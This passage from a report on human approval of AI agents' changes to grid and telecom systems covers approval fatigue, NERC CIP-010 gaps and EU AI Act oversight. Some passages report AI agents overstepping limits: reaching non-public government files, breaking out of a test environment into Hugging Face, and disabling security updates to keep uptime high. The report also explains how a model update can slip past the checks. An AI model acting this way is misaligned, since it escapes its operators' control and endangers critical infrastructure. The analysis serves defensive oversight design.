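Anthropic used these results to justify making its automated checker the default, and reports that the checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer on a live system. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, who may have differed in more than tiredness. Still, 13.6%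 is so low that prompts like this could be a dependable safeguard only if these weaknesses had distorted the result a great deal.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure". A grid operator that follows this advice needs much more effective review than the kind in Anthropic's experiment.

People without a software background also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did. Excluding that action,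 participants still approved 32%, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant then asked to take an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, yet they still reported feeling in control. Writing rules first did not make these people stricter when a request arrived, though recruitment for this group was not fully random and the 67% covers only actions their rules required the assistant to ask about.

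People who approve less closely may be supervising in a different way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. This can work well for code that a programmer can restore, but it works less well for a command that disconnects a substation, because customers have already lost power by the time anyone interrupts.

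In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on its perceived risk, their trust in it and the time they had. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so tools should not treat them as a settled preference.

### When a fault looks like good work

Long before language models, psychologists and engineers studied people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, which they call automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two of the best-known reviews. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the failures to how people divide their attention. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed mostly systems that advise doctors, and also found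 that relying too much on automated advice could lead people to wrong decisions. These older systems mostly gave an alarm or a recommendation, while a language model can also give a fluent argument for what it recommends.

The most detailed recent experiment on agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants were told that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, and they found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%).

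In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their typing and mouse movements were not very informative either. Participants who found the fault spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log of clicks would therefore be poor evidence that an approver had examined a change.

Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when people found the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. People who find a fault also need time to repair it, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped the others find it. The result is consistent with the falling detection rate in the workload calculation but does not confirm its numbers.

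Participants found 28% of these faults in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed, though practice may also have helped. A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the tests had failed on the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when they had done one faultless task in between. These numbers are small, but reviewers of an agent that usually succeeds would mostly be in the second situation.

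General distrust of AI may not do much to keep approval from becoming a formality. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than those written by people, but the range of checks they reported was largely the same for both.

Studies of doctors are more encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples and abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harm from adopting wrong AI advice in only 0.2% of observations.

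These percentages are shares of all cases, including the many where the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, following it blindly can do harm in at most 1% of them. The figures are encouraging about how well doctors and AI performed together in those trials, but they don't show that the doctors would catch most of an AI's mistakes.

### From programmers to control rooms

None of these experiments involved people who run power grids or telephone networks. The percentages should not be applied to them, because the work, training and stakes differ. A control room operator can lose a certificate and knows that a mistake could cut off a city, while Anthropic's paid testers risked nothing. Anthropic also cautions that its findings on how people use Claude Code may not apply outside software.

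The comparison is closest for approving configuration changes, because reviewing a firewall rule at a desk is much the same work as reviewing code. The rule that admits 256 addresses is the same sort of fault as the hidden ones in Dissanayake's experiment, because the vendor connects and the obvious test passes. A firewall rule is shorter than most code, which should make it easier to check. But programmers often learn within days that they approved something broken, while an unnecessary opening in a firewall may go unnoticed until an intruder uses it, which gives approvers little chance to learn from their mistakes.

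An operator confirming a switching action in real time has less time than a programmer reviewing code, can't test the action on a copy of the grid the way a programmer tests code, and may have alarms going off. The older research on pilots and the military is therefore probably a better guide than studies of coding. It gives no reason to think that training fully prevents mistaken approvals, though expertise seems to help. In the programming experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so a utility should choose approvers more for their knowledge of the network than for their familiarity with the agent.

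That knowledge may also fade. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the practice they need to step in. An engineer who has written firewall rules for ten years can judge an agent's rules well, but someone who joins the utility after the agent takes over may never write enough rules to learn how.

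The workload problem does carry over to utilities, because their approvers also have limited time. It is minor for a utility that makes only a few changes a week. But a utility that lets an agent adjust hundreds of settings a day has the same problem as the software company, however qualified its approvers are.

### Was approval already a formality?

One could argue that agents don't weaken human approval, because it often did very little before agents made the changes. The FCA found that change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and three Nokia engineers reviewed the faulty Optus procedure without noticing the missing step.

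The newer studies support the sceptic too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment both before and after the surge in AI-written code. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects and found that at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by people. The difference was mainly in what reviewers wrote. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's work.

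The sceptic is right that experts did not study every change in the past, and an operator should not compare agents with that imagined standard. But if approval did so little, something else must have kept the great majority of changes from causing incidents. This was probably partly because the engineers who wrote the changes knew the systems, had tested their work and would be called at night if it failed. A colleague who approved such a change after a glance was often relying on that engineer, with good reason.

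An agent's change may lack that protection because nobody understood the change before it reached the approver. The approver's quick look, which used to be a second check, is then the only one. The number of changes also matters. At the FCA's average incident rate of 1.6%, a firm that makes 40 changes a day has an incident about every day and a half. If an agent made 400 changes a day of the same quality, the firm would have more than six incidents a day.

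## Does an update to the agent itself count as a change?

Under CIP-010-4, an update to an AI agent needs authorisation only if it alters the software, patches or open ports on a computer the standard covers. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor can replace the agent's model without altering anything the standard requires the operator to record. CIP-010-4 remains the default until CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Under CIP-010-5, whether an update needs authorisation depends partly on how each operator defines its own security controls.

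### What can alter an agent's behaviour

The most obvious way an agent changes is by getting a new model. Vendors often keep the product's name when they replace the model behind it, so users may not notice. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, warns in the *Model Version Drift* entry of its threat list that such an update can cause unpredictable changes. A system tested with the old version can then fail or become insecure.

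Changes to the prompt, the agent's standing instructions, matter too. Suppose the utility's prompt tells its agent to "open only the ports the vendor has requested". After several failed connections, an engineer changes this to "make sure the vendor's connection works". The new wording gives the agent a reason to open more ports than the vendor requested, even though both versions sound harmless.

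A new data source can also change the agent's decisions, as Amazon found when an agent drew bad advice from an outdated wiki. New tools and wider permissions change which actions the agent can take. The vendor may also switch on a feature that adds several of these at once.

An agent can get worse when nobody updates it. Guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, describes "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. If the utility buys firewalls from a different maker, an agent that wrote good rules for the old ones may write poor rules for the new ones. The new firewalls would go through change management, which is a good time to retest the agent.

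### Which updates the grid standards cover

The table assumes that the utility runs the agent on its own server and that the CIP standards cover that server. This is likely if the agent controls who gets through the control centre's firewall, but NERC has not ruled on it.

| Update | Baseline change under CIP-010-4? | Needs authorisation under CIP-010-5? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Probably, as a new version of installed software | Probably, because NERC's examples include software updates |
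| Revised prompt | Only if the utility counts prompts as custom software | Only if the agent is itself a security control |
| New data source | No, unless it opens a port | Only if the agent is itself a security control |
| New tool | Only if it needs new software or an open port | Probably, if it needs new software or an open port |
| Wider permissions | No | Unclear, though CIP-004 requires operators to authorise access |
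| Feature switched on by the vendor | Only if it comes with new software or opens a port | Depends on what the feature does |

Prompts are a borderline case of custom software. NERC says custom software may include scripts an operator develops for its own use, and a prompt does a similar job. Treating prompts as custom software is safer, but the utility then has to authorise every edit, even a spelling correction.

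The baseline's largest gap is that it omits permissions. Giving a read-only assistant permission to edit the firewall probably matters more than any other update in the table, but it doesn't change the software, patches or ports.

CIP-010-5 replaces the baseline with a test of whether a change alters the behaviour of a security control. This test also leaves a gap when an agent edits the firewall. Updating the agent's model does not change the firewall, which behaves differently only once the agent adds its next rule. If a person authorises each rule, that person can still refuse a bad one. But if the utility has given the agent standing authorisation, that authorisation covers the new rule too. The utility could then argue that the update needed no authorisation because no control had changed yet, and that the rule needed none because the agent was already authorised. The agent would then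 decide which outsiders to admit to the control centre under a new policy that nobody at the utility had chosen.

A utility can close this gap by naming the agent as one of its security controls, since NERC lets each operator define which controls count. Any update that changes how the agent judges firewall rules would then need authorisation. But a broader definition creates more work and more ways to violate the rules, so utilities have a reason to choose a narrow one.

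The drafters put changes to how a malware scanner works in scope, but left out the regular list of new threats that it downloads. A new model is closer to the first, because it changes how the agent reaches its decisions. A vendor might argue that a model update is like the threat list, but that comparison better fits reference data that the agent looks up, such as a refreshed list of known software flaws.

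### When the agent runs in a vendor's cloud

Suppose the utility's server runs only a small connector program that sends each request and the firewall's configuration to the vendor's cloud, where the model writes a rule and sends it back. The vendor then replaces the model. The utility has installed nothing, and the connector's version, patches and ports are unchanged.

Keirsten Brager of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber made this point in two articles in September and October 2026. The first, *AI Change Management for Utilities*, describes three ways AI can change without entering a utility's change queue: a vendor turns on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years ago, an employee connects an approved tool to new data, or a model update alters the recommendation on an operator's screen.

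The utility may also find out late that something has gone wrong. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* cites the OpenAI agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government portal in June 2026. OpenAI ran both the agent and the test it was in, but didn't learn of the access for about eight weeks. Brager infers that a utility will usually know less about a vendor's agent than the developer does. This is true of the agent's internal workings, but the utility has its own record of every rule on its firewall, so it can notice a change in the agent's behaviour without the vendor's help if somebody compares the new rules with the old ones.

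In 2025, a year before their report on AI tools, FERC's auditors found that some companies used cloud services without ensuring compliance with the CIP standards or overseeing the services properly, according to JD Supra's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. They also identified risks in using the cloud for systems that control electronic access, and an agent that manages a firewall from a vendor's cloud could well be such a system. The US Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector on 1 December 2026, but it is voluntary and mentions the CIP standards only once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*.

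### Ampyx Cyber's list of changes

Brager's October article lists seven kinds of change to an AI system that should make a utility reopen its decision to grant access or approve a change. The table paraphrases Ampyx Cyber's list and gives some of the evidence it recommends keeping.

| Change to the AI tool | Why it matters | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or service account | Affects who can act and whether anyone can trace it | Owner, approval and review records |
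| Permissions | Can turn read-only help into action | Permissions before and after, with access tests |
| Connected systems and data | Extends what the tool can reach | Connection diagrams and lists of allowed destinations |
| Model version | Can alter behaviour under the same product name | Model ID, date, release notes, test results and rollback decision |
| Human approval points | Decides whether the tool advises or acts | Workflow settings and sign-offs |
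| Features managed by the vendor | Add abilities without a change request | Contract terms on notice, feature list and how to disable each feature |
| Software package | Brings in new code | Proof of source and integrity, with test records |

This is a consultancy's reading, not a ruling. Brager calls the reading's connection with FERC's 2026 staff report "analytical". Ampyx Cyber advises utilities on compliance, so it benefits if they think they have more to do. Still, the reasoning is sound, because AI tools often change between access reviews.

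The list has no separate entry for a revised prompt, although the September article includes prompts among the changes that can alter behaviour. A utility that adopts the list should add an entry for prompt revisions.

Utilities usually ask whether a change could disrupt operations. Brager wants them to also ask, before each AI update, whether it expands what the tool can monitor, recommend or carry out. If an update lets one agent control several sites, as in the wind farm example, the utility may need to reconsider whether those systems are still low impact.

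A one-off inventory is not enough to answer such questions. New York's utility regulator ordered 12 utilities to report all their uses of AI by 16 November 2026. Brager warns that a report could be accurate when a utility files it but no longer describe what the system does a month later.

### What integrity means for a remote model

Operators must check the source and integrity of new software before installing it. A supplier can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file, for operators to compare with the hash of their own copy. If even one character of the file has changed, the two hashes almost certainly won't match.

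When the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the operator has no file to check. It can confirm that it is connected to the vendor's server and that nobody altered the reply on the way. The reply may include a model ID, but the operator has to trust the vendor's word that the named model produced the reply.

The requirement to check software probably doesn't apply to a remote update. CIP-010-5 requires the check before "installation", and only if the software's source provides a way to do it. CIP-010-4 requires it only for changes to three of the five baseline elements (operating systems or firmware, commercial or open-source software, and patches), as NERC's comparison of the two versions shows. A prompt that the utility records as custom software is therefore exempt under CIP-010-4.

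Even for a model on the utility's own server, the check would not show whether the agent still behaves as it did when the utility approved it. The drafters wanted to make sure that software is not counterfeit and that nobody has modified it without the supplier's awareness. A genuine update that makes the agent worse at writing firewall rules passes the check, because the supplier made the change deliberately. The utility has to test the agent's behaviour to detect such a change.

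### An update that passes every check

Suppose the utility authorised a cloud agent in January to manage vendor connections. In February, a vendor asks for access from four monitoring servers, and the agent writes four rules, one for each address. The agent's own vendor installs a new model on 3 March. A week later, another company makes a similar request for four servers. The new model writes a single rule that admits a block of 16 addresses, because this is shorter and will still work if the company moves a server, but 12 of those addresses have no reason to connect.

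The new rule is tidy, and many engineers would have written it the same way for an office network. If the agent handles ten such requests in a month, it lets in 120 addresses that nobody asked for.

Under CIP-010-4, all five baseline elements are unchanged on the server that runs the connector, on the firewall, and on the machine behind the firewall, which already accepted connections on that port. Texas RE's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) v9.0 to v10.0 Change List* shows that auditors ask for the baseline configuration "installed in production", and the utility can provide a complete and accurate one. The 35-day check finds no deviation, and no integrity check was required because the utility installed nothing.

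Under CIP-010-5, the firewall rule needs authorisation, but the utility can cite the January record. If the control centre is high impact, the utility must also test the rule first. The test confirms that the four servers can connect and that a machine outside the block cannot, so the rule passes. The rule also passes the check afterwards if the agent described the rule's purpose as "admit the company's monitoring network". The 35-day check doesn't have to include perimeter rules.

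A simple program would have stopped the first of these rules, whichever model wrote it, by rejecting any rule that admits an address not named in the request. Without such a program, the utility might not notice the bad rule until somebody reviews the firewall by hand. Going back to the old model would not remove the rules that the new one wrote. The utility would have to examine every rule written since 3 March, which it can do only if it knows the date of the update.

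### Ways to control updates, and their costs

The most direct protection is to have the vendor provide a fixed version of the model and change it only when the utility agrees. This would have prevented the update on 3 March. But vendors retire old versions, so the utility will eventually have to move to a new one, possibly at an inconvenient time. A fixed version also keeps its known weaknesses, and the vendor may still edit the prompt and tools around it. Running the agent on the utility's own equipment gives more control, and CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking vendors whether this is possible, but the utility would then have to buy the hardware and employ people to maintain it.

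A contract can also require the vendor to give notice of updates. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that vendors disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A clause requiring only this would not cover the update on 3 March if the vendor believed it was an improvement, so the utility needs a broader clause covering any new model, prompt, tool or feature. The vendor should give notice, and access to the new version, early enough for the utility to test it.

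Some buyers already ask suppliers about this. Risk Ledger's *Network Trace*, a supplier questionnaire, asks whether the supplier has a formal process for changing AI models, with a rollback plan and notice to clients. Risk Ledger also asks whether the supplier evaluates the effects of model changes, including changes to third-party models (its example is Amazon's Bedrock service). The answers are self-reported, though, and a small utility may be unable to get a large vendor to promise more. The CIP-010 rule on software integrity does not help, because NERC excluded contract terms and the vendor's adherence to them from its scope.

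The utility can gather its own evidence by keeping a set of past requests, with the rules its engineers considered correct, and running the agent on all of them after each update. In the example, this test would have shown that many of the new model's rules were broader than the correct ones. Detecting rarer faults requires a larger set. If the new version writes a bad rule for 2% of requests, a set of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing no failures, while a set of 150 has about a 5% chance. Because agents are inconsistent, the utility should also run the old version several times to learn how much its results normally vary.

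The computing time for such tests may cost little, but somebody has to save the firewall's earlier configurations, decide what the right answers were and update the test set as the network changes. The utility also has to know when the vendor updates the agent. If the vendor gives no notice, the utility could run a small part of the test set every night and investigate if the results change.

An update to the agent is easy to record. ServiceNow's *Create change request for AI assets*, part of the instructions for a widely used ticketing product, describes a form with fields for an AI system's new version number, models, prompts and test data. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, has drafted a requirement that companies document, test and approve changes to AI models before deployment, under their ordinary rules for software changes. HITRUST also suggests measuring the percentage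 of models changed without documentation, which a utility could do for its agents too. To avoid sending every edited prompt to the change board, a utility could approve a class of small updates in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration allows for some AI medical devices.

Finally, the utility should be able to turn features off. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate control over when AI features are on, and to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. In the example, the utility could stop the agent from applying rules as soon as the nightly test results shifted, while still letting it draft them. Engineers would then have to apply the rules themselves, so they need to stay in practice. After each update, the utility should check that the features it disabled are still off.

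## What have regulators and security agencies said about AI agents?

Security agencies in several countries advise operators to have a person approve an AI agent's high-impact actions, but this advice is voluntary. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will legally require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which is a looser requirement than approval of each action. Some binding rules, such as CIP-010 and the British two-person rule, already require approval of changes but don't mention AI.

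### AI in operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025. It covers AI, including language models and agents, in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

Its advice on approval depends on what the AI does. If an AI system only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through their existing change management process. For example, if an agent only drafted the vendor's firewall rule, the utility would treat the draft like any other change request.

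The agencies are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology when no person is in the loop, citing safety and the risk that AI will respond too slowly for the equipment. The guidance does not call for a ban or specify how much unsupervised control is acceptable.

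Some AI systems update control logic, the instructions that determine how a machine responds to its sensors. For these systems, the agencies recommend adding points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state. For example, an AI system might adjust a substation's voltage controller without approval within a narrow, preset range. It would have to wait for an engineer if the adjustment was larger, if two sensors gave conflicting readings, or if the substation had switched to emergency operation.

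An agent that edits firewall rules is harder to classify. It doesn't move any equipment, but a bad rule could stop the control room's commands from reaching a substation. An operator could reasonably treat the agent as active, since its changes take effect before anybody reviews them.

The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Safety here means physical safety, so the warning covers a decision to keep an overheating transformer in service but probably not the choice of a port number. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network for AI to analyse, so that the AI has no permanent connection into that network. An agent that edits the control centre's firewall fits this design poorly because it needs some inbound access.

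The agencies' main concern about overload is false alarms, which distract operators and can lead them into further mistakes. They advise operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a system checks 10,000 readings a day, of which 10 show a real fault. If it catches 9 of the 10 but raises an alarm for 1% of the normal readings, it will produce about 100 false alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve will be real. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that asks for approval whenever it is unsure.

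The guidance also warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration or voltage readings. It gives no advice on how many AI recommendations a change board can properly review.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

Six of these agencies addressed the subject again in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance of May 2026, which covers agents in all kinds of computer systems and sorts the risks into five categories. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the utility's firewall.

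| Risk | What can go wrong | Example with the firewall agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | It was authorised to add vendor rules but can also switch off logging |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions once, at start-up | The agent keeps adding rules for a vendor whose contract ended that morning |
| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended | Told to keep vendors connected, it opens every port they try |
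| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | A monitoring agent reports a false fault, and the firewall agent "repairs" it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | The logs don't show which of two agents widened a rule |

The agencies give an example of a behaviour risk that is relevant to grid and telecom operators. An agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because installing them requires a reboot. This would keep availability high but make the system easier to attack.

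The guidance tells organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions until a person has approved them. It recommends checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the network). Opening the vendor's port lets traffic in, but it seems to belong with these examples because it also creates a path through the control centre's perimeter. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

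Organisations should classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and how easy they are to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. ITIL's categories lack this safeguard. The safeguard still leaves room for mistakes, because the designer may be a vendor whose default settings suit an office better than a control centre, and people can misjudge a change, as they did when they labelled the Optus firewall upgrade "no impact".

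The agencies also recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. This is harder to reconcile with that principle, because it works only if the agent recognises the uncertainty. An agent that misreads a request and so writes a rule for 256 addresses may not detect any. An operator therefore also needs a fixed list of actions that always require approval, whether or not the agent detects uncertainty.

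The agencies want a central service to check every request automatically, verifying the agent's identity and whether it may do what it is asking to do. They do not ask for a person to approve every action. They warn that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if nothing checks it again. Under CIP-010-5, an auditor might still accept in March a standing authorisation signed in January, but the agencies' advice would also have a program compare each of the agent's March actions with what that authorisation permits.

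### Low-risk tasks only

In the introduction to the May guidance, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

Taken literally, this would rule out most uses where approval matters. Adding a rule to a control centre's perimeter firewall is not a low-risk task, no matter who approves it. Even drafting the rule could go against the advice, because the agent would need to read the existing configuration, which is sensitive. The December guidance also says network diagrams are among the most valuable data for an attacker, and advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside company.

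The same document also explains how to approve high-impact actions, partly because approval serves as a backstop. The agencies want controls to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". They also describe how an organisation can gradually give an agent more access as it learns the agent's limits. An operator can follow both parts of the advice by starting with easily reversed changes on unimportant equipment and treating any request to go further as a change that needs its own approval.

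The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start small on 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and ways to review, audit and reverse what agents do. It said an agent's autonomy should increase only as "confidence and assurance measures mature". Confidence is weaker than assurance, as Rogers found after relaxing its checks. An operator should therefore decide beforehand which tests an agent must pass before it gets more autonomy.

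The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the broadest wording on approval in a statement of 11 August, which responded to another incident. The statement recommends keeping a person in the loop "to review, approve and monitor agent actions" and advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This is practical for someone whose agent books flights, but a network operator whose agent makes 400 changes a day would immediately run into the workload problem.

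The May guidance recognises part of that problem. It warns that agents can outpace human monitoring, and that their logs may be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find what matters. But it sets no limit on how many requests one person should handle and doesn't suggest testing whether approvers catch faults.

Reserving approval for high-impact actions reduces the approvers' workload. If approvers have 480 minutes a day and the operator classes 10% of 400 daily changes as high-impact, they can spend 12 minutes on each high-impact change. If a more cautious operator classes 30% that way, they have only 4 minutes for each. More caution in classifying changes can therefore make each approval less thorough, unless the operator also hires more reviewers or lets the agent make fewer changes.

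### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most of an operator's agents will probably fall outside this category.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the AI Act to mean that an agent is high-risk only if the operator's government has also identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. Electricity network operators and providers of public telecom networks can be critical entities, but a small one might not be. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a local one. The guidelines are not binding,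 and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to a European Parliament summary. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

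The law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from McCann FitzGerald, explains that systems already in use on the first of these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. An operator that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant design change. It arguably should, since a new model can change every decision the agent makes.

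Updates to systems already under the Act are subject to a separate test, which is whether they count as a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that plans for regular model updates in its original assessment may therefore be able to make them without repeating the assessment. Such a plan resembles a standing authorisation and has the same weakness if it describes the updates too vaguely.

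### Is a configuration agent a safety component?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The regulation's introductory text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency.

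An agent that opens firewall ports for vendors would probably not qualify under this test, because its purpose is to automate routine work. The Commission's draft also excludes AI used solely for cyber security, which would weaken any argument by the utility that the agent qualifies because the firewall keeps attackers away from dangerous equipment.

However, the definition has a second branch. In Osborne Clarke's copy, a component also counts if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever the component is for. Suppose a telecom operator uses an agent to change the routing in its national core network for efficiency. A mistake could stop people from calling an ambulance, and the Optus outage was linked to two deaths. On a literal reading, such an agent could be a safety component.

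By contrast, the Commission's draft requires a system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to count as high-risk, and it excludes network optimisation from that category. The draft dates from May, two months before the amendment, so the final version may differ. The table shows whether several agents are likely to be high-risk, based on both the amended definition and the draft.

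| What the agent does | Likely to be a safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handles trouble tickets or predicts network load | No | The Commission lists both as outside the category |
| Adjusts mobile sites for a crowd | Probably not | It optimises the network |
| Opens firewall ports for vendors | Probably not | It automates work and doesn't physically protect anything |
| Changes routing in a national core network | Unclear | A failure could block emergency calls |
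| Shuts down grid equipment to prevent damage | Probably | Its purpose is to protect people or property |

Two electricity examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. The Commission classifies AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies while a grid is operating, to support decisions on matters such as grid stability. But it classifies AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check as not high-risk, because such a system only enriches the operator's decision. A control room assistant could match either description. The Commission asked for comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, and the final guidelines need to settle this point.

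The second example is also hard to reconcile with the draft's general rule that human involvement does not change a system's classification. The rule makes sense, because without it a provider could escape the law just by requiring a person to nominally approve a high-risk system's output.

Under the draft, the Commission would assess a group of linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so an operator could not avoid the duties by splitting the work among several agents. An operator can also become a provider and take on the heavier duties that the Act places on a system's developer. This could happen if a grid company bought a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk and connected it to its circuit breakers to prevent damage.

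### What human oversight means under the Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

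None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act does have such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a suspect's face from camera footage. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Legislators did not extend this requirement to critical infrastructure.

An operator might therefore comply even if its agent makes hundreds of changes a day, as long as a competent person can follow what the agent is doing and step in. But Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which the operator uses it. For an action that a stop button cannot undo, such as disconnecting a substation, a supervisory authority could reasonably conclude that oversight is effective only if a person approves the action first.

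Article 14 also requires the system's design to help its overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency called automation bias. This goes further than the security agencies' advice on approval, but awareness may not help much. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most hidden faults even though they had been warned.

The Act could also produce information about failures, because providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, these include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Few outages are irreversible, so one like the Rogers outage might not count under this part of the definition. It would count if it led, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

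### How the statements compare

The agencies and the EU largely agree that people should be involved, but they differ on when. The agencies want a person to approve a high-impact action beforehand, while the AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in.

| Statement | Binding? | Approval of an agent's actions | Overloaded or overtrusting approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance on operational technology | No | Recommendations go through the existing change process, and active control without a person is limited | Warns of false alarms and lost skills |
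| May 2026 guidance on agents | No | A person approves high-impact actions beforehand | Warns that agents can outpace monitoring |
| Australian statement of July 2026 | No | A person approves high-impact or sensitive actions | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No general approval rule, but people must be able to override and stop the system | Requires support for awareness of automation bias |

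The security agencies in the first three rows are separate from the regulators that would investigate an outage. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security signed both sets of joint guidance, but Ofcom enforces Britain's telecom security rules and the CRTC regulates Canada's telecom operators. A regulator may agree with the guidance, but a security agency's signature does not commit the regulator to it.

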